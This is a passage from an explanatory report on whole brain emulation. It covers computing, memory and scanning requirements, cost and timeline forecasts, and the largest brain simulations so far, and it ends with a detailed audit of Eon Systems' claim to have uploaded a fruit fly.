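| Single molecules | 10<sup>25</sup> molecules × 31 bytes = 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> terabytes | 10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>43</sup> |

The first row contains an error, since its entries multiply to 10<sup>19</sup>. The electrophysiology row is also ambiguous. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 1,000 operations per *millisecond* for each compartment, which gives 10<sup>21</sup>, but then count 1,000 operations for each of 10,000 steps per second. They call all these figures debatable and claim only a rough order of magnitude. A factor of ten matters little because the choice between modeling spiking neurons and single molecules changes the processing required by 25 orders of magnitude.

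The memory estimate for spiking neurons is probably too low. Four of the eight bytes per synapse identify the neuron it connects to, but four bytes can distinguish only 4.3 billion targets, and the brain has about 86 billion neurons. The other four bytes hold one variable each. A one-byte variable has only 256 possible values, so a learned change of 0.1% of a synapse's range would round to zero. Using the more usual four bytes per variable would raise the total to at least 20,000 terabytes.

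No computer like today's could feasibly run the single-molecule model. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that can do 1.74 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, would need about 10<sup>17</sup> years to simulate one second. If each operation erased one bit at body temperature, running the model in real time would take at least 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> watts by Landauer's principle, more than 100,000 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

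### Counting spikes instead of time steps

Besides the limit based on bit erasures, Carlsmith's 2020 report gives an estimate based on the brain's mechanisms. He assumes 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses and neurons that fire 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, so the synapses together receive 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes per second. At 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike received, that comes to 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

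That is far below the 10<sup>19</sup> that the spiking row actually implies, mostly because the roadmap's model updates every synapse a thousand times a second, even when no spike has arrived. If a synapse receives one spike per second, 999 of those updates have no spike to process.

Carlsmith's range is for matching the brain at its tasks by any method, so it doesn't estimate what an emulation needs. But his way of counting is useful for emulation too. In an *event-driven* simulation, the computer updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how much the synapse's variables have decayed since the last spike. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this could cut the processing by several orders of magnitude. The saving is smaller in a busy, densely connected network, where keeping track of all the events takes a lot of processing. This method also doesn't help much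 with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, whose voltages and gates change continuously.

### Why memory is now the bigger problem

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing to be a more serious obstacle than memory. Since then, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the speed of processors has grown by a factor of about 3 every two years, the speed of reading memory by 1.6, and the speed of the links between chips by 1.4. El Capitan does about 42,400 times as many operations per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory. Its processors are fast enough for the roadmap's printed figure of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, but its 5.4 petabytes of fast memory could not hold the 8 petabytes (8,000 terabytes) of synapse data.

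We can see which limit matters most by counting chips. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, reads about 3.35 terabytes per second and does about 6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> ordinary 32-bit operations per second. For the spiking model in real time:

- 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s takes 150,000 chips.
- Holding 8,000 terabytes takes 100,000 chips.
- Reading all 8,000 terabytes at every one of the 1,000 steps per second takes 2.4 million chips.

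An event-driven version that read each synapse once a second would need the combined reading speed of only about 2,400 chips. But it would still need the same 100,000 chips to hold all the synapses in memory.

Emulating a mouse brain would take much less computing power and memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each of its 70 million neurons needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes. The total is about 0.1 petaFLOP/s (10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s) and 1 to 2 terabytes. A single modern chip is fast enough, but the largest-memory chip they mention holds 288 gigabytes, so the model would need at least four to seven chips.

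Schons's 2026 essay gives the same memory requirement but puts processing at 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s, at least 50 times the lower estimate of 0.1 petaFLOP/s. The lower estimate probably covers only the neurons' own equations and leaves out the synapses. With 10<sup>11</sup> synapses, ten operations per update and the usual 10,000 updates per second, the synapses alone would need 10 petaFLOP/s.

Schons estimates that emulating a human brain would take 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, or roughly 20,000 chips that would spend most of their time moving data. This assumes the simplest kind of neuron model. More detailed models could have hundreds of compartments per neuron, and the 2025 report's estimates also leave out neuromodulators, glia and all long-term learning.

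### The scan is much bigger than the model

To map a mouse's connectome, microscopists would have to photograph about 500 cubic millimetres of brain. If each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) is 10 nanometres wide, a cubic millimetre contains 10<sup>15</sup> of them:

$$500 \times 10^{15} \text{ voxels} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 10^{18} \text{ bytes}$$

That is an exabyte, or roughly a million times the 1 to 2 terabytes of the simple model. (Zanichelli and colleagues misprint the number of voxels as 5 × 10<sup>11</sup>, but their exabyte figure is correct.) A human brain would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, over 2,000 times as much.

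The images are so large because they record the brightness of every point in the tissue, including the insides of cells, and software needs all those points to follow a thin fibre from one slice to the next. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of the cubic millimetre of cortex that MICrONS mapped would take up nearly 4 megabytes per synapse, whereas a simple model might store 8 bytes per synapse.

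The size of the scan is therefore a poor guide to the size of the model. Scan size also depends strongly on resolution. With 25-nanometre voxels, a scan of the mouse brain would fit into 64 petabytes. Compression software has reduced such images by a factor of up to 128 without harming the tracing of neurons. Discarding the images after extracting the synapses would be risky, though, because nobody yet knows which details a faithful model must include.

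Moving the scan data looks feasible. Scanning a human brain in a year would produce about 600 terabits per second before compression. The detectors at CERN's particle collider produce more than ten times that, and discard or compress most of it immediately.

### What scanning costs in 2026

Proofreading has been the main expense. Software that traces neurons makes mistakes, such as joining two cells or cutting one in half, and people have to find and correct them. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading.

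The second figure has probably fallen a great deal. Correcting the nearby branches of one large cortical neuron in a mouse takes about 40 hours, or $400 at the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume. At that price, 70 million neurons would cost $28 billion. PATHFINDER, a program that Google researchers released in 2025, increased the throughput of proofreading 84-fold on high-quality images. Nobody has tried it on anything near the scale of a whole brain, but if the improvement held, the cost would drop to about $330 million. It could be lower still, because most mouse neurons are in the cerebellum and many are simpler than the one in this example.

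Schons now expects the first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones tens of millions, assuming software takes over nearly all the proofreading. Elsewhere in the essay, he describes a path to a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. He multiplies by a thousand for a human brain, so the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. To get one for $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent. Adding recordings of activity from the same animal costs considerably more.

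*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates that scanning a human brain would cost around $100 billion with electron microscopes and about $4 billion with expansion microscopy. The lower figure is more a target than a current price. It assumes 16,000 microscopes working for a year, and it depends on combining the fastest existing microscope with a method of preparing tissue that researchers have so far used only with slower ones.

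### The largest simulations so far

Simulations have reached the human brain's number of neurons. It is much less clear what they tell us about a human brain.

Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a human-scale cerebellum, with 68 billion simple neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, on Japan's K computer. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. They took cell densities from anatomical studies and sampled the connections from bell curves. They then checked the cells' resting firing rates and a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. During the reflex, certain cells in the model varied their firing between 50 and 80 spikes per second. Experiments in various animals have found rates from 20 to 100, a range so wide that many wrong models could also fall within it.

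The Fudan University model of the human brain's 86 billion neurons has 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 600 per neuron. Schons estimates that this is a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The researchers estimated the wiring from scans of one author's brain at a resolution of 3 millimetres. The model ran slowly mainly because its processors had to wait for messages from one another, and its speed varied by almost a factor of two depending on how often the neurons fired.

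The researchers adjusted the model until its activity resembled functional MRI recordings, and reported a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. The model also predicted how pleasant or unpleasant people would find a set of pictures, with a correlation of 0.655. One 3-millimetre cube of brain contains about 2 million neurons on average, so the comparison with MRI tested their summed activity and could not show whether the model simulated any individual neuron correctly.

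In 2025 a Japanese and American team used the supercomputer Fugaku to run a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The model divides each neuron into several compartments, which makes it much more detailed than the human-scale models, but this team also lacked a complete connectome for the animal.

The Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram started in Switzerland in 2005, prioritized detail over size. Its largest recent model covers 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons of 60 shapes and 14.2 billion synapses. The project's software placed the neurons at realistic densities, connected them where their branches came close together, and pruned the connections to match measured synapse counts. The model's response to simulated whisker movements matched recordings from animals to within milliseconds. Critics such as the neuroscientist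 Yves Frégnac objected that this wiring is only statistically realistic. As with the lobster circuits, many different settings might have produced the same activity.

In 2009 Markram said it would be possible to build a human brain model within ten years. The European Union funded the Human Brain Project, which he initially led, from 2013 to 2023. The project produced brain atlases and simulation software, but no working model of a human brain.

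A very large simulation with guessed parameters shows that a machine can store and update that many variables, and how fast. It also gives a fairly good estimate of the computing resources a later, better model would need, because multiplying by a wrong synaptic strength takes as long as multiplying by the right one. The wiring can change this estimate, since the chips will have to exchange more messages if the real brain has more long-distance connections than the builders guessed. Because a simulation can run just as fast with the wrong synaptic strengths, its size is not evidence that it behaves like a brain.

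We may learn more about the biology from a much smaller model. In 2020, Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute built a model of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simple ones. They compared it with recordings of individual neurons and used the mismatches to predict how the real wiring differs from their first version. Other experimenters later confirmed some of the predictions. In 2023, another group found that the model did not correctly reproduce the pattern of electrical currents across the layers of the cortex, and improved the match by changing the model's connections.

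### How the roadmap's dates have held up

Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated when a million dollars would buy a big enough computer. They assumed memory per dollar would grow tenfold every 4.8 years. For processing, they used two trends, a cautious one from ordinary computers (tenfold every 6.4 years) and an optimistic one from supercomputers (tenfold every 3.7 years).

| Level of detail | Memory | Processing, cautious | Processing, optimistic |
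|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Proteins | 2034 | 2093 | 2048 |
| Single molecules | 2069 | 2201 | 2111 |

The optimistic trend badly underestimated the cost. It implied that 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s would cost $1 million in 2019. El Capitan reached 1.74 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s in 2024, and machines of its class typically cost about $600 million, so 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s cost around $345 million even five years later. The cautious trend implies about $650 million for 2024, which is within a factor of two.

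AI chips would lower the cost somewhat. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations per second and has sold for roughly $30,000, so reaching 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second would take about 1,000 chips, or $30 million. But the chips reach this speed only when multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, and brain simulations do little of that.

The dates in the table were for hardware alone, and a project with a billion dollars could have bought its computer many years earlier. An emulation would also have needed a scan, the missing parameters and tests, so "2019" was not an estimate of when the first one would run.

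### From a range of levels to a range of dates

The table also shows that uncertainty about the level of detail makes the date uncertain. On the cautious trend, each extra factor of ten adds 6.4 years, so 25 factors of ten add 160 years, which is the gap between 2042 and 2201 apart from rounding.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to deal with this by treating every unknown as a random draw. Each of his 100,000 simulated futures works like this:

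1. Draw the level of detail from a bell curve centred on detailed electrophysiology, with a spread of about one level. This sets the processing that the emulation needs.
2. Draw a budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Fit a curve to a random resample of historical data on computing power, and find the year when the budget buys enough.
4. Draw a year in the next three decades when serious work on scanning begins, then draw how long the scanning and the neuroscience take.
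5. Emulation arrives when the last of the three (hardware, scanning and neuroscience) is ready.

In futures where emulation arrives, the median date is 2064, half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080, and 2.4% come before 2040. In 20% of all futures, the hardware never becomes good enough, so the overall chance of an emulation by 2064 is about 40%.

The result depends heavily on the third step. Sandberg's main version uses a curve that levels off. When he fitted a plain exponential to the same data, the median moved to 2115, because that curve follows the slower long-term trend instead of the rapid progress after 2000. The draw for neuroscience is even less certain. Sandberg assumes that the problem of turning a scan into a working model has a solution, and says there is probably no way to estimate how long such open-ended research will take. He fairly describes the exercise as combining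 his own guesses, but a reader can change one guess and see how the date changes.

Hardware could also be ready long before the science. In some of Sandberg's scenarios, the brain turns out to be simple and the scientific breakthrough comes late, when computers are already so cheap that a million dollars runs billions of emulations at once. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, working models of smaller animals give people decades of warning.

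The neuroscientists in the 2024 survey on memory gave a median guess of about 2125, but Schons offers a much earlier date. He thinks the first convincing mouse emulation might cost about a billion dollars in the 2030s, and the first human one tens of billions by the late 2040s. He calls this optimistic, makes it conditional on success with a fly or a fish first, and says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. His budget for the human emulation is less than the $100 billion he gives for a human connectome at current prices, so it relies on scanning becoming much cheaper. He expects the first emulations to be generic brains built from many people's data.

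### Is it worth funding?

Some people want to fund emulation because they hope trustworthy human minds running as software could help keep superintelligent AI safe. This argument depends heavily on timing. The 2026 memo's author expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. Even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is later than that.

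Very capable AI could speed up the remaining work, but some of it is slow for physical reasons. Cultured neurons, for example, take one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. The memo estimates 3 to 12 months for learning the neurons' update rules, 2 to 4 for testing the method on mice and 2 to 4 for a human scan, a total of 7 to 20 months if the steps are done in sequence and little goes wrong. It concludes that emulation could come several years after AGI, but probably not within months.

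The memo also estimates that one emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run at most about five times faster than a person. Hiring a person would be cheaper at those prices. On a very simple calculation, spending $100 million now would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by about three in a million.

That last number is the product of several guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The running cost depends on the level of detail. No company could run even one emulation if the model has to simulate proteins, but an emulation might be cheap to run if something much coarser than spiking neurons is enough. The obstacles would then be the scan and the missing parameters. The argument about timing is stronger, since a finer level of detail would only delay emulation further.

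The LessWrong post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a complete emulation would be very helpful, but that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would mostly give AI developers new ideas and so bring dangerous AI closer. One reader largely agreed, but thought mapping connectomes would do more good than harm.

None of this does much to weaken the scientific and medical reasons for the work. A model that helped explain epilepsy would be valuable even if AGI came first, and it might not have to cover a whole human brain.

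For those purposes, the best early investment is probably detail-first studies of small animals. Schons thinks about $100 million would pay for a serious attempt to emulate a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's. If it showed that spiking neurons are enough and that a model can leave out proteins, the estimate for a human brain would fall from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. On the roadmap's cautious trend, computers would meet the lower requirement 51 years earlier.

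## Auditing a claim: the emulated fruit fly

Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, says it has emulated a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), announced a virtual insect with "91% behavior accuracy" and called it "a real uploaded animal". The company's video shows the fly walking across sand, cleaning its antennae and eating a slice of banana, while dots representing neurons light up alongside. Outsiders can check most of the claim because other groups had already published the main components (a wiring map, a model of the brain and a model of the body).

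### The maps

The brain model behind the video uses the FlyWire project's map of one adult female fly's brain, published in October 2024. The map has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, and proofreading it took 33 person-years, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). It leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn the brain's commands into coordinated leg movements.

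Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped both parts in a male. They found 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. Seven microscopes took 13 months to image the tissue, and proofreading took another 44 person-years. The journal *Cell* published the final version, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, in September 2026. (A different group published its own map of a fly's brain and nerve cord three months earlier. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* says that it adds the connections to the rest of the body.)

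Even the finished map of the male fly has gaps. Software detected 312 million places where a neuron receives a signal, but only 40.1% of the connections have an identified neuron at both ends. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* reports these 125 million connections. Most of the others end on small fragments that nobody has attached to a cell. A model can tolerate this if every type of neuron loses about the same share of its synapses, because the relative numbers stay the same. If some types lose far more than others, the model will underestimate their inputs.

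### A brain model with one fitted number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of the FlyWire map, with 127,400 neurons, into a running model. (*Drosophila* is the fruit fly's scientific name.) Every neuron is of the integrate-and-fire type and follows the same equations:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{\tau}$$

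Here $v$ is the neuron's voltage and $g$ is the combined signal from other neurons. The signal fades over $\tau = 5$ milliseconds and the voltage leaks away over $T = 20$ milliseconds. The neuron rests at −52 millivolts, spikes at −45, and then resets. When neuron $j$ spikes, $g$ in each neuron $i$ that it contacts jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by

$$w_{ji} = \pm\,0.275 \text{ mV} \times (\text{number of synapses from } j \text{ to } i)$$

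The voltage responds slowly, and by the time it reaches $g$, most of the signal has faded. Solving the equations shows that the voltage rises by at most 16% of the jump, so one incoming spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least about 160 synapses. Usually several neurons have to fire close together in time.

The sign of a connection depends on which chemical the sending neuron releases. Software predicts the chemical from the appearance of each synapse, and the whole neuron is assigned the majority prediction. Acetylcholine excites, while GABA and glutamate inhibit. The model treats the 7% of neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine as ordinary excitatory neurons, although these chemicals are neuromodulators and often act quite differently.

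Shiu and colleagues took the voltages and times from earlier studies and fitted only the 0.275 millivolts. They adjusted it until stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times per second made a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the tube through which a fly feeds. (Lappalainen and colleagues, by comparison, fitted 734 numbers for the visual system alone.)

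All the neurons stay silent until something stimulates them. That simplifies the model, but inhibiting a neuron that is already silent has no effect.

### Feeding and grooming

Shiu and colleagues tested the model by using light to switch particular types of neuron on or off in living flies. In the largest test, they switched on 106 types in and around the brain's feeding region. The model predicted that 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 that it predicted would not, 4 did.

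That is 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%, but only 14 of the types had any effect, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. The positive predictions are much better evidence, because 10 of the 11 types the model picked had an effect, whereas 11 types picked at random would have included only one or two that did.

The model also got some surprising cases right. One group of taste neurons responds to low concentrations of salt, and researchers had suggested that these neurons attract flies to salt. The model instead predicted that they would suppress feeding, though less strongly than neurons that detect bitter tastes. In living flies, switching on either group reduced the response to weak sugar water, but only the bitter neurons stopped flies from responding to strong sugar water.

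Shiu and colleagues looked at two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. Both connect directly to a neuron that triggers antennal grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that this neuron would respond strongly only to the first group, although the synapse counts alone suggest that both would activate it. Recordings from living flies matched this prediction. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's signal, but the researchers hadn't tested that explanation in a fly.

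These predictions depend on the actual wiring. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths, stimulating the sugar neurons activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation that used the real map.

The model fails to reproduce the effects of some neurons. A type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, but in the model that second neuron is already silent. Another type, Usnea, is necessary for feeding in real flies but not in the model. Blocking the production of neuropeptides in Usnea had the same effect on flies as silencing it, so its influence probably depends on neuropeptide signaling, which the model leaves out. The model's predictions about bitter taste also depend on the assumption that glutamate always inhibits neurons. Glutamate can excite some fly neurons, and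 when Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory everywhere in the model, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding.

This is a much better record than the worm's connectome had in the experiments by Randi and colleagues, but the tests were easier. The worm study measured how strongly each neuron responds to every other one. Most of the fly tests were yes-or-no questions about two well-studied circuits. Shiu and colleagues also say the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

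### Where the 91% comes from

Andregg's announcement doesn't explain the figure. The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) quotes Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, as saying that a later company blog post didn't either. The figure almost certainly comes from the 2024 study by Shiu and colleagues, which Andregg cites for the neuron model. They compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments and found that 91% were correct.

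The 106 neuron types in the large test account for most of those 164 predictions. Without them, the success rate is 84%, or about 49 out of 58. Many of the remaining predictions are about whether a particular neuron responds to a taste, or whether silencing it reduces feeding.

The 91% is therefore a success rate for predictions about neurons in a model that had no body. It doesn't measure how much of a fly's behaviour the virtual fly reproduces or how accurate its movements are. The company's technical account doesn't compare the virtual fly's behaviour with a real fly's.

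Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading?* gives a second figure, attributing to Eon the claim that the virtual neurons' firing matches a real fly's with 95% accuracy. That may be a garbled version of the 101 correct predictions out of 106. Those experiments recorded only whether the proboscis moved, so they couldn't show how closely the firing matched.

### What moves the virtual fly

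Two days after the announcement, Eon Systems published a much more careful description, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The virtual fly's body is NeuroMechFly, another group's physics simulation of a fly with 87 joints.

When the virtual fly touches food or gathers dust, the program stimulates the corresponding sensory neurons in Shiu's model, which then runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time. The program reads the activity of a few chosen neurons, converts it into commands and lets the body move for 15 milliseconds before starting again.

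Most of the chosen neurons are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. A real fly has over 1,000 of them. Eon uses one type to set walking speed, two to steer and a few to start grooming, while MN9 triggers feeding. The team set by hand how strongly each one affects the body.

The brain model therefore helps determine when the fly walks, turns, grooms or eats, but a controller coordinates the six legs. NeuroMechFly's developers had already trained that controller to walk by imitating real flies. For grooming, the brain model also triggers a movement that the body's software carries out. The flickering activity in the visual system comes from Lappalainen's model, and Eon Systems describe it as somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

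According to Gizmodo, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the company, had written that viewers were not watching "a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology". That is a reasonable description of how the fly's behaviour is chosen, but it is misleading about the leg movements, which come from a controller that learned by imitation.

Eon Systems compare their method to predicting a car's motion from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. This is a sensible way to connect two models. But a car's smooth running is evidence about its engine, so the driver, here the brain model, can be judged only by the route. The equivalent of the route is what the virtual fly did, which was to walk towards food, stop to groom when dust built up, and eat when it arrived.

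### The reaction

The LessWrong post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a three-line script could produce much the same video by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. NeuroMechFly's developers had already shown their virtual body doing similar things without any connectome.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body trained to walk can hide a bad brain model, because the body turns even noisy or badly timed signals into normal steps. The setting may also have been so simple that the fly had only one sensible thing to do at any moment.

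Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington made a related point with an experiment. Her team connected a simulation of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* to a virtual fly's body, and the fly walked after they used machine learning to train the link between the two. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, who helped develop the fly vision model, says any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly.

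Brunton's result applies most directly to systems with a trained link, but Eon says its team set the link by hand. With a fixed link, random wiring would probably fail at feeding, judging by Shiu's shuffled maps. But neither the worm's brain nor Shiu's model has to compute how a fly walks, so in both cases the walking is very weak evidence about the brain.

Another critic, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, told The Verge that the company was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because the map lacks details such as neurotransmitters and the strength of connections. This criticism is slightly unfair to Shiu's model, which includes predicted transmitters and estimates connection strength from the number of synapses. But Nayebi is right that nobody measured the strengths, and the model also leaves out the receptors.

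Some of the criticism came from the company's own advisers. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, who also worked on the male map, said he had advised Eon not to announce an upload without very good evidence.

Andregg stood by the claim. He told The Verge that the fly "isn't a perfect replica", but that uploading comes in levels and nobody yet knows how much biology it requires. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, was more cautious. He told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the system was not a full copy of a fly, and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

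Andregg is right that emulations can differ in how faithful they are, but his standard for a partial upload is too broad. As the LessWrong post says, it would also cover Shiu's model before it had a body, and any brain model that uses anatomical wiring.

### The audit

We can calculate an upper bound from the male map. Berg and colleagues imaged 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue, which would weigh 0.082 milligrams at the density of water. A sphere of that volume has a radius of 0.27 millimetres, and the Bekenstein bound for a sphere of that mass and radius is 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> bits. The real tissue is longer and thinner, so its bound is somewhat higher. The entropy of the same mass of water gives a much lower limit of 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> bits.

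The model's wiring takes up far less space. The male map has 25.6 million connected pairs of neurons, and 4 bytes per pair are enough to record the target and the number of synapses. That is about 100 megabytes, or 8 × 10<sup>8</sup> bits. A shuffled map is the same size and has the same upper bound, but it doesn't make the fly feed.

| | Shiu's brain model | Eon's virtual fly |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, including the nerve cord | 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> bits | The same |
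| Goal | Predict which neurons drive feeding and antennal grooming | Show a brain model steering a body; the company announced it as an upload |
| Level of detail | Spiking neurons with no shape and identical properties | The same, plus a model of vision that hardly affects behaviour |
| Source of parameters | Synapse counts and predicted transmitters from one female; other values from earlier studies; one fitted number | The same, plus links to the body set by hand |
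| Learning | None | None |
| Neuromodulators | Treated as ordinary excitation; no neuropeptides | The same |
| Body | None | 87 joints, with a pre-trained walking controller |
| Computing cost | About 5 minutes per simulated second on one processor thread | Not stated |
| Tests passed | 91% of 164 predictions, mostly yes-or-no | No comparison with real flies reported |
| Tests not tried | Precise timing, most other behaviours, memory | Shuffled wiring or a script in place of the brain, conflicting cues, memory |

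Computing power is not the obstacle here. boat.horse's *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobbyist's system that runs the whole male map with Shiu's neuron parameters. The system runs on a gaming graphics card at 1.46 times the speed of a real fly, while also processing webcam images and driving a small walking machine.

The goal is harder to identify. The virtual fly combines one female's wiring with a body based on another fly and values from many more, so it can't be a copy of any one animal. If the goal is a generic fly, the model still can't do most of what flies do. It can't form memories, and it has no hunger, so the same sugar always has the same effect. Shiu's model doesn't even meet Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of a minimal brain emulation, because its cell types differ only in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit other cells.

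### How much the wiring explains

The brain model deserves more credit than the video. With one fitted number, it predicted the effects of switching on neurons that nobody had tested, and its results corrected a mistaken idea about salt. The LessWrong post criticizes Eon but calls this a striking demonstration of how much information wiring carries.

Some of the evidence also concerns causes, not just outputs. The model predicted that silencing any one of six types of neuron would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water, and five of the six predictions were correct. A model with the wrong mechanism would be unlikely to get that many right. The model may therefore be a rough emulation of parts of the feeding circuit, and not only a simulation.

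That falls far short of an emulated fly. Feeding and antennal grooming are close to reflexes, with a fairly short path from sensation to movement, and the fitted number came from the feeding circuit itself. Success there is little evidence that the model would work for courtship, navigation or learning. It is also weaker evidence about human brains than Andregg suggests when he calls it "great for the feasibility of full emulation". Mineault notes that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and largely determines what the brain does, whereas much of the function of a mammal's cortex comes from learning.

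The release of the male map led to a wave of similar demonstrations in September 2026, with virtual flies playing the video games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. Mineault looked at those with public code and found that most didn't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had trained on a single track and couldn't play others. In some projects, the program trained on top of the connectome was so flexible that the connectome hardly mattered.

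### Three experiments

The easiest useful experiment is to replace the brain while keeping Eon's body and hand-set links. One version would use the real map, another a shuffled map, and a third the three-line script. The researchers would have to choose the scoring in advance and include situations in which the cues conflict, such as dust on the antennae just as the fly reaches food, or sugar mixed with something bitter. If the real map matched living flies better than the script did, the brain model would be contributing something to the behavior that the video can't show.

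Another experiment would remove the walking controller. The male map includes the nerve cord and its motor neurons, so signals could in principle travel from the senses to the muscles through mapped connections. Researchers could stimulate the neurons that start walking and see whether the six legs step in the right order. They could then silence neurons in the cord and check whether the model stumbles the way a real fly does. Mineault calls a full loop like this "a research-grade problem". Failure might only mean that the muscles or the timing of the synapses were wrong. Success would be strong evidence, because nobody would have trained the model to walk.

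The hardest experiment would test memory, much like the proposed maze experiment with mice. Researchers could train ten flies to avoid one of two smells, map their brains, and ask another team to use the models to identify which smell each fly had learned to avoid. Proofreading ten whole nervous systems would take 440 person-years at the male map's rate of 44 each, but mapping only the mushroom body, the brain region most involved in learning about smells, might be enough. Shiu's model estimates a connection's strength by counting synapses. If learning changes how strongly a synapse works without changing the number of synapses, even a perfect map would give all ten models the same preferences.
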